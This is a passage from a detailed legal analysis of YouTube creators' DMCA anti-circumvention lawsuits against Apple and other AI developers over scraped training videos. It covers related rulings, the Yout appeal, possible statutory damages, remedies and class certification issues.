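The creators needed only one valid measure to keep their claim, but the judge concluded that they had sufficiently alleged that "each" of the five is an access control. His reasoning is weakest for CAPTCHA challenges and IP blocking, where it depends on his point about continued access.

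The creators do not cite Birotte when they respond in their brief to the Copyright Office's objection to rate limits, so he may not have addressed that objection. Apple could accept his reading of the statute and still argue that he was wrong about IP blocking.

The facts also differ. Snap's researchers chose the clips in Panda-70M, which they could hardly have done without the footage, whereas Apple's researchers used an existing list. Birotte's ruling therefore supports the creators' reading of section 1201(a), but it does little to show that Apple, rather than a supplier, fetched the videos.

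### Ted Entertainment v. ByteDance

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the Northern District of California ruled against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, one week before Seeborg's decision. The creators accuse the company of scraping YouTube to train models such as MagicVideo, which makes videos from text and images, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026).

Law360 reported two findings. The creators had plausibly alleged that ByteDance harmed them, and that it circumvented "at least some" of YouTube's protections.

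A plaintiff in federal court must also have suffered a concrete injury, and section 1203(a) of the DMCA lets only a "person injured" by a violation sue. A company accused of scraping might argue that it injured nobody because the video stayed on YouTube and kept earning money. Besides lost advertising revenue, the creators in the Apple case allege that scraping a video doesn't signal interest to YouTube's recommendation system and that the creator loses control of the file.

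Apple did not make lack of harm one of its three grounds for dismissal. It could still argue that without harm the creators lack constitutional standing, because a defendant may challenge a federal court's power to hear a case at any time. Corley's finding suggests that this challenge would probably fail on the complaint alone, though Apple could try again if discovery showed that its alleged downloads did not harm these creators.

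The phrase "at least some" comes from Law360's summary and could mean that Corley doubted the allegations about particular measures. Or she may have stopped once she had found enough to sustain the claim, since a judge deciding a motion to dismiss does not usually strike out the weaker theories behind a valid claim. Either way, her decision is consistent with Birotte's ruling that each measure could be an access control, because the finding Law360 reported concerns which measures ByteDance got past. A company might defeat the rolling cipher without ever encountering a CAPTCHA, even if both control access.

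### Whether eight courts rejected Apple's arguments

The creators began their August brief by telling Seeborg that "eight courts" had considered and rejected Apple's arguments. They had made a more careful claim in the Snap case in June. According to MLex's *YouTube creators oppose Snap motion to dismiss US copyright claims* (2026), they said that every district court to consider the issue had refused to hold that YouTube's measures fall outside section 1201(a).

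The creators cite eight decisions from six judges in six courts, since the judges in the Udio and Suno cases each ruled twice. Their statement that courts have "uniformly" denied motions to dismiss such claims is wrong for two of the eight. In *Yout*, the company accused of circumvention was the plaintiff, and the court granted a motion to dismiss its suit. In *UMG v. Suno*, the judge was deciding whether to let record labels add a claim, rather than ruling on a motion to dismiss.

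The decisions also differ in how much they settled, and Birotte went furthest in *Snap*. DeMarchi decided in *Cordova* that restricting access to downloadable files is enough. The judge in *Yout* thought that measures that keep users from reaching the place where downloadable files are stored are plausibly access controls.

In the Udio cases, Judge Alvin Hellerstein left open the main question, which is whether YouTube's measures are access controls. In one of his orders, Hellerstein (2026) recounted that the companies suing Udio alleged that YouTube lets people stream music but prohibits permanent copies, and that it protects its content with measures including the rolling cipher. In April he found it plausible that these measures "regulate access" and that Udio circumvented them, but he wrote that the access-control question "requires a greater factual record than the pleadings contain".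 He took the same position in May, in a suit by the musician Tony Justice.

Suno opposed the labels' new claim as futile, arguing that YouTube's measure inhibits copying but does not control access, as Saylor (2026) explained in *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno*. In this first Suno ruling, Judge Saylor held that a measure can be an access control without preventing all access, a legal point that goes against Apple's comparison with an opaque box. He left Suno's argument undecided because it "cannot be resolved on the pleadings". Two days later he let Justice's claim against Suno proceed too. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor denies Suno’s motion to dismiss except to state law claim* (2026) says he followed his earlier ruling that the alleged measures involved access controls, "not simply" copy controls. Given what he had written on 18 August, he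 probably meant that the plaintiffs had alleged access controls, not that they had proved them.

In *Edland*, the judge found it plausible that the power cooperative had bypassed YouTube's measures "when it successfully" copied and distributed the plaintiff's videos. That reasoning would also cover someone who filmed the screen with a phone, so the decision does little to distinguish copying from circumvention.

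Still, the postponements hurt Apple more than they seem to. Nobody disputes that the public can watch YouTube videos. If that were enough to defeat a claim under section 1201(a), Hellerstein and Saylor would have needed no more facts, and Udio and Suno would have won. By asking for more facts, both judges necessarily rejected that argument.

The creators were right that no court had accepted Apple's public-access argument, but wrong to call the law "settled" later in their brief. They also told Seeborg that whether YouTube's measures effectively control access "cannot be resolved on the pleadings", which undercuts that claim. The record these judges want would have to show, among other things, whether YouTube's server refuses every request without a correct signature.

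### The Yout appeal

*Yout v. RIAA* could produce the first appeals court decision on YouTube's measures. Yout runs a website that lets people save YouTube videos and music. Google removed many of Yout's links from search results after receiving DMCA notices from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels. Van der Sar (2025), in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube’s Alleged Copyright Barriers*, reports that this cut into the site's advertising revenue. Yout's operator, Johnathan Nader, sued the RIAA in 2020, asking a Connecticut court to declare that the site does not violate the ban on circumvention.

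Yout's main argument, which is almost the same as Apple's, is that nothing restricts access to YouTube videos, because anyone with a web browser can watch them. The RIAA replies that Yout is confusing permission to watch a stream with permission to download a copy.

Because Yout was the plaintiff, the judge had to accept its factual allegations and read them in its favor, but Yout still lost. In the other ten cases, the same rule helped the side complaining of circumvention. In that respect, *Yout* is the strongest of the eight decisions the creators cite. But the court concluded only that Yout had failed to show that it does not circumvent. The creators cite the decision with "cf.", the signal lawyers use for a case that supports a point by analogy.

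Nader appealed to the Second Circuit in 2023, with support from EFF and the software platform GitHub. In late November 2025, Van der Sar described the dispute as ongoing. The Second Circuit had probably still not ruled by 24 August 2026. Lawyers are supposed to note any result on appeal when they cite a decision, and the creators cited the 2022 decision that day without mentioning one.

A win for Yout would bind the New York courts hearing the cases against Udio and Runway. Seeborg would still have to follow *VidAngel*, but Apple would have its first appeals court ruling that accepts its argument about these particular measures. If Yout loses, the effect will depend on the court's reasons. The Second Circuit could hold that the rolling cipher is an access control, or merely that Yout's complaint left out necessary facts. Because Yout supplies a tool to the public, it could also be liable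 under section 1201(b) even if the cipher controls only copying, an alternative the creators don't have against Apple.

### The creators' other suits

The creators have brought essentially the same claim against at least seven companies. *Apple, Amazon seek dismissal of Ted Entertainment's DMCA anti-circumvention cases* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) lists six suits as of July, against Apple, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI, and the seventh is against Snap. The creators have defeated motions to dismiss by Snap, ByteDance and Apple.

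Judge Beth Labson Freeman is due to hear OpenAI's motion next, on 17 December 2026 in San Jose, according to Ted Entertainment's brief in that case. The creators sued both OpenAI and Apple on 3 April, but rewrote only the Apple complaint before the August briefs. If the OpenAI complaint lacks the details they added in July to answer Apple's objections, Freeman could rule for OpenAI because of that omission, without disagreeing with Seeborg about the law.

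The creators filed the Nvidia case earlier, on 26 November 2025, and NVIDIA's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss* (2026) set a hearing before Judge Edward Davila for 28 May. The suit against Amazon concerns its video model, Nova Reel. Law360 reported that Amazon's motion to dismiss challenges the factual basis of the claim.

The creators' August brief mentions no win or loss against Nvidia, Amazon or Meta. Those three courts had probably not ruled by then, since the creators would have wanted to cite a win and Apple's lawyers a loss.

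If the creators lose one suit, the other defendants might not benefit. Given Amazon's approach, for example, a judge could find the evidence linking Amazon to a dataset too weak without deciding whether the rolling cipher is an access control. Apple would benefit only from a ruling on the statute or on how YouTube's measures work.

### How much the rulings bind Seeborg and an appeals court

None of the other ten decisions binds Judge Seeborg. He must follow *MDY* and *VidAngel*, but DeMarchi's ruling in *Cordova* carries no extra weight for coming from the same district. Seeborg can also reconsider his own October order at any time before final judgment.

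District judges pay attention to one another's rulings, especially when the facts are the same. It would be awkward for the Northern District of California to let the creators proceed against ByteDance and then dismiss a nearly identical claim against Apple a week later. The rulings also show that judges outside the Ninth Circuit find *VidAngel* useful, since Judge Hellerstein cited it in April although he was not required to.

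But the eleven rulings are not independent of each other. At most nine judges wrote them, and later judges could read the earlier rulings. Three of the cases have the same plaintiffs and very similar complaints. Each plaintiff could also describe YouTube's measures in the language of section 1201(a), knowing that the judge would have to accept the description. The rulings' agreement is therefore better evidence of how to write a complaint that survives than of what will happen when Google's engineers testify.

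Judges have also ruled differently on similar technology, as they did in July on Google's SearchGuard. The outcome may depend on what the plaintiff says about the measure.

The number of district court rulings would matter even less on appeal. The Ninth Circuit decides legal questions without deferring to the lower court, so it could disagree with all eleven decisions. *VidAngel* and *MDY* would bind it unless a larger panel of its judges or the Supreme Court overruled them. Neither case involved free streaming, so the court would have some room to accept a version of Apple's argument.

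To appeal the October order now, Apple would need Seeborg to certify that it involves a controlling question of law on which there is "substantial ground for difference of opinion", and that an immediate appeal could end the case sooner. The Ninth Circuit would then have to agree to hear the appeal.

The run of losses makes it harder, but not impossible, for Apple to show a difference of opinion. In *Reese v. BP Exploration* (2011), the Ninth Circuit said that a new question can qualify even before courts have disagreed about it, if fair-minded judges might reach different answers. One such question is whether public viewing defeats a claim under section 1201(a). Apple could not rely on the dispute over whether YouTube's server rejects requests without a valid signature, because that depends on evidence. If Seeborg, like Hellerstein, left the status of the measures to be decided on a fuller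 record, an appeals court would probably want to wait for that record too.

An early appeal by any of the companies could still decide most of the creators' cases at once. The suits against Apple, ByteDance, OpenAI, Nvidia, Snap and Amazon are all in courts within the Ninth Circuit, so a published opinion from that appeals court in one case would bind the judges in the others.

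## Damages, injunctions and the proposed class

Section 1203 of the DMCA sets out what a court can order Apple to pay or do if the creators win. If each video counts as one violation, the three plaintiffs' own claims are worth at most $1.27 million in statutory damages. The total could reach hundreds of millions of dollars or more only if Judge Seeborg lets them represent other creators, and he has not yet decided whether to do so.

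### What section 1203 allows

Under the official text in govinfo's *Civil remedies*, a winning plaintiff can choose between actual and statutory damages at any time before final judgment. Actual damages cover the plaintiff's losses plus any profits the defendant made from the violation. Statutory damages are $200 to $2,500 "per act of circumvention" and require no proof of how much the plaintiff lost.

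Actual damages would be hard to calculate. The creators say in Ted Entertainment's original complaint that AI developers have begun to pay for training videos, and that Apple's alleged scraping cost them license fees and held back that market. They would need evidence of what a developer would have paid for their videos, such as eight golf lessons. To recover Apple's profits, they would have to show that Apple made money from a model its researchers described in a paper, and that some of that money came from the circumvention.

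Statutory damages avoid most of these problems. A plaintiff must still have suffered some injury. The judge in the ByteDance case found that these creators had plausibly alleged one, according to Law360.

A court can reduce the award, even to zero, if the violator proves that it did not know it was breaking the law and had no reason to believe it was. Apple could point out that only two of the eleven known rulings on YouTube's measures came before 2026, and neither bound a California court. That argument would be much weaker if Apple's records showed that the software switched addresses each time YouTube blocked it.

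The court can also triple damages for a repeat violation within three years of an earlier judgment, but the creators have not won such a judgment against Apple. The court may order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees, so the creators could recover their fees or have to pay Apple's.

### The $150,000 figure

Some accounts of the lawsuit greatly overstate the possible damages. AI Law Wiki's *Ted Entertainment v Apple Inc* reports that the creators want up to $150,000 per violation, and the wiki's *Ted Entertainment Sues OpenAI Apple Amazon DMCA 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for the suits against OpenAI and Amazon.

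In their original complaint against Apple, the creators request statutory damages under section 1203 "up to the maximum allowed by law per violation". That maximum is $2,500.

The $150,000 figure comes from section 504, which covers copyright infringement. A court can ordinarily award $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Congress raised that upper limit from $100,000 in 1999, according to govinfo. The creators accuse Apple of acting willfully, but section 1203 has no higher range for willful circumvention. A judge could still consider willfulness when choosing an amount between $200 and $2,500.

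The maximum award for willful infringement of one work is 60 times the maximum for one act of circumvention. If the creators had registered all 508 of their listed videos in time and proved willful infringement of each, they could have sought up to $76.2 million. But section 504 allows only one award per work, however often a defendant copies it, while section 1203 allows one for each act of circumvention. The total under section 1203 therefore depends heavily on what counts as one act.

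### What the damages could add up to

*Panda-70M* (Chen, Chao and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes cutting 3.8 million videos into 70.8 million clips. The table multiplies each of those counts, and the plaintiffs' 508 videos, by the lowest and highest statutory awards. The resulting totals are illustrations, not forecasts.

| If each of these is one act | Number | At $200 each | At $2,500 each |
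|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiffs' listed videos | 508 | $101,600 | $1.27 million |
| Source videos in the dataset | 3.8 million | $760 million | $9.5 billion |
| Clips in the dataset | 70.8 million | $14.16 billion | $177 billion |

The creators' count of source videos is lower, at about 3.1 million, and it is unclear why. With that count, the middle row would range from about $620 million to $7.7 billion.

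The two larger rows assume that Apple is responsible for downloading every video and circumvented an access control each time. They also assume that every owner belongs to the class, which is unrealistic because the class covers only people and companies in the United States and YouTube has creators worldwide.

A court might also find an award in the billions unconstitutional. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a company made about 1.85 million unlawful robocalls, and the minimum penalty of $500 per call came to $925 million. The Ninth Circuit held that such a total can violate due process if it is wildly out of proportion to the offense, even when each penalty is lawful, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether this one did. Apple would probably make the same argument if the creators won a large class award, since even $200 may be far more than a creator lost from one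 download.

### What counts as one act

Section 1203 does not define an "act of circumvention". According to govinfo, certain violations of one part of section 1201 count as such acts when a court calculates damages, but that part concerns copy controls for videocassette recorders and does not help count downloads. In their original complaint, the creators say that each act is a separate violation, but do not say where one act ends and the next begins.

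Counting by video is probably most sensible. If the rolling cipher protects every video, as the creators allege, a program that downloads 100 videos gets past it at least 100 times. Apple might argue that running one program over a long list is a single act, but then the award for taking three million videos could be the same as for taking one.

Counting by clip makes less sense because Snap, not Apple, decided where most of the clips begin and end. Snap's software cut each video where the scene changed, then rejoined neighboring pieces that looked similar, producing clips that average 8.5 seconds. A fast-cut comedy video could therefore bring far more in damages than a golf lesson filmed in one take, even if Apple obtained both in the same way. Source videos average about 19 clips each, so counting by clip would make the minimum award for an average video about $3,700, more than the maximum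 if the video counted as one act.

The creators would have a stronger argument for calculating damages per clip if Apple's software returned to YouTube for each one, but it did not need to.

Counting acts in smaller units would produce even stranger results, since one video could involve hundreds of requests and a program might get past three or four measures to obtain a single file. The creators have a stronger argument for counting a second download of the same video as another act, because Apple would have repeated the whole process.

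The number of acts of circumvention may depend on which measure the creators can prove Apple circumvented. One change of internet address could let a program download thousands of videos by hundreds of creators. If the creators could prove only that Apple changed addresses, the number of acts might be fairly small, and it would be unclear which creator should receive the damages for each.

Most section 1201 damages awards offer limited guidance because they involve tools or services:

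- In *Sony v. Filipiak* (2005), a federal judge in Northern California counted each of the more than 7,000 chips that the defendant had sold for getting past PlayStation's protections, and awarded about $6 million.
- In *Blizzard v. Reeves* (2010), another California federal judge awarded $200 for each of the 427,393 members of an unauthorized World of Warcraft server, or about $85 million.

The jury verdict against VidAngel, the film-filtering service, is a closer comparison because VidAngel did the circumventing itself. In 2019 the jury awarded the studios $1,250 for circumvention on each of 819 titles, a little over $1 million in total. It also awarded $75,000 per title for infringement, or about $61.4 million.

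VidAngel had decrypted one disc for each title, so the jury would have reached the same number by counting discs. The verdict supports counting by video when each video is downloaded once, but it does not settle how to count when someone circumvents a measure several times to get one film. At the VidAngel rate, damages for the plaintiffs' 508 videos would be $635,000.

### Impounding and destroying the files

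In the amended complaint, the creators also request "impoundment and remedial destruction" of the video files that Apple allegedly obtained. Apple objects that the DMCA does not address what people do with a work after circumvention, quoting *Corley* and a 2010 Fifth Circuit decision. It also cites *DISH Network v. Dimarco* (2012), in which a Nevada judge impounded devices used to violate the ban on circumvention tools. Apple says the judge noted that DISH recognized some other products it wanted impounded were not proper targets.

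To support the request, Ted Entertainment's August brief cites section 1203(b)(1), which allows injunctions "to prevent or restrain a violation". It also cites *Apple v. Psystar* (2011), which it describes as upholding an order to destroy infringing products under the DMCA. In that case, Apple had sued a company that sold computers running the Mac operating system without permission.

The creators are right that a remedy can cover more than the unlawful act itself. A court can order a burglar to return a painting even though the burglary was complete when he left the house. But the court's power to grant the creators' request has to come from section 1203, and the section's wording does not fit that request well.

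Section 1203 deals with impounding and destruction separately from ordinary injunctions. A court may impound a "device or product" that it has reasonable cause to believe was involved in a violation, and may order its destruction after finding a violation. That would cover a program that solved the rolling cipher. A downloaded video is the result of the alleged violation, so it is hard to call it a product "involved in" the violation. In infringement cases, by contrast, section 503 expressly allows courts to order the destruction of unlawful copies.

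*Psystar* does not solve this problem, because Apple had won on both infringement and circumvention in that case, and even the creators describe the order as covering "infringing" products. The creators have no infringement claim against Apple. They could argue that destroying the files would discourage future circumvention by taking away its benefits, but an order to delete old files does not directly "prevent or restrain" another download.

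An order forbidding Apple to circumvent YouTube's measures again would fit section 1203 better. The creators would still have to show that they need it, since courts do not grant injunctions automatically after finding a violation. The alleged downloads of the Panda-70M videos took place in 2024 or earlier, so the creators would need evidence that Apple is still downloading videos this way or is likely to resume.

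Apple said in July that it would renew its objection to the destruction request if the case survived, which it has. Apple may have to wait until the creators prove a violation. In *Whittlestone v. Handi-Craft* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a court cannot strike a request for damages from a complaint merely because the law does not allow those damages. Apple acknowledged the decision in its first motion but argued that it did not protect a request unrelated to the creators' only claim.

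### Whether an order could reach the model

A court probably could not order Apple to destroy a trained model under section 1203. The model is a product in the everyday sense, but Apple would have trained it after the downloads, so it was not "involved in" circumventing anything. Running the model does not circumvent YouTube's measures either, so a ban on using it would be hard to justify as a way to prevent another violation.

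The creators' request for destruction, as Apple quotes it, covers only the video files. Deleting them would not change a model already trained on them. Training adjusts a model's parameters and does not store a copy of each video, although a model can memorize some of its training data. The creators' original complaint therefore overstates how a model works when it says that content "is stored in its neural network" and cannot be deleted or retracted. Apple could remove the influence of particular videos by training a new model without them, at considerable expense.

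US authorities have required companies to delete models, but under other laws. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and agreed to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors in *Bartz* required it to destroy the pirated book files but not its models. Apple could agree to delete a model in a settlement even if a court had no power to order it.

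### Who would be in the class

The original complaint defines the class as all creators or rights-holders in the United States whose YouTube videos Apple obtained "at the file level" by circumventing YouTube's measures. This definition is broader than the one in ClaimDepot's *Class action alleges Apple secretly scraped and trained its AI on YouTube*, which describes the class as creators whose videos Apple took through Panda-70M. The complaint's class could also include creators whose videos are only in Apple's internal collection of 42 million, if Apple got those from YouTube by circumvention.

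The creators estimate that the class has thousands of members. They leave the start of the class period for the court to set when it decides how far back claims can go.

Unless Judge Seeborg certifies the class, he can award damages only to the three plaintiffs. Few other creators could afford to sue alone. Damages for Matt Fisher's eight videos would be $1,600 to $20,000 if each video counted as one act, much less than a case against Apple would cost. That difference is one of the better arguments for a class action.

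Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the creators must show that the class is large, that its members' claims raise common questions, and that the three plaintiffs have typical claims and would represent the class fairly. To recover damages for the class, they must also show that the common questions predominate over individual ones and that a class action is the best way to resolve the dispute.

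Whether the rolling cipher controls access and whether software like yt-dlp circumvents it are strong common questions for the creators, because the answers should be the same for most videos. The creators also do not need to separate registered videos from unregistered ones. If they choose statutory damages for the class, the court would not have to calculate each creator's losses.

The creators also argue that the claims are alike because all the videos went into the same model. That argument helps them much less, because training is not part of a circumvention claim.

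### What could divide the class

The proposed class includes only people whose videos Apple got by circumventing a technological measure, which is the main thing the creators have to prove. If Apple won, the class would have no members, and other creators could argue that the judgment did not bind them. The Ninth Circuit has said that courts may not certify such "fail-safe" classes. The creators could fix this by defining the class by the videos Apple downloaded, without mentioning circumvention.

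Ownership is a harder problem. The creators say they can identify class members by matching each video link to its channel, but that shows who uploaded a video, not who owns the copyright. A channel may have posted someone else's film, sold its rights, or made a video with several partners. The phrase "creators and/or rights-holders" could also let two people claim damages for the same video.

Creators may also differ in what they have permitted. YouTube lets them publish under a Creative Commons license, which allows others to reuse a video with credit. Since December 2024 it has also let them choose which outside companies, including Apple, may train AI models on their videos. Apple could argue that creators who made either choice have different claims from other creators, though neither choice necessarily permits anyone to bypass YouTube's measures.

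The three plaintiffs' claims may also be unusually simple because they allege that they uploaded their listed videos only to YouTube. Other creators might have offered their own videos as free downloads elsewhere, and Apple could then argue that the public could already get those files without passing any technological measure.

The date of a download matters too, because YouTube's measures change. If Apple fetched all the Panda-70M videos within a few months in 2024, the court could probably examine the measures once for the whole group. If the class also covers Apple's internal collection, the court might need to split the class into groups by date, because those downloads could have spanned several years.

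Whether the proposed class can proceed could depend on proof of download. A video's presence in Panda-70M does not establish that Apple obtained it, and the researchers may have wanted only some of the listed videos. A complete download log would show which videos Apple obtained, for every creator at once.

Such records mattered in *Bartz*. Judge Alsup certified a class of copyright owners whose registered books Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries that had usable catalogs. He excluded another collection, Books3, whose books were harder to identify.

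Without a log, the creators could try to prove the downloads with a sample. But a sample might show that Apple obtained 80% of the listed videos, but not whose videos were in the other 20%. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that every class member must have suffered a concrete injury to recover damages, so the creators would still need a way to exclude people whose videos Apple never obtained.
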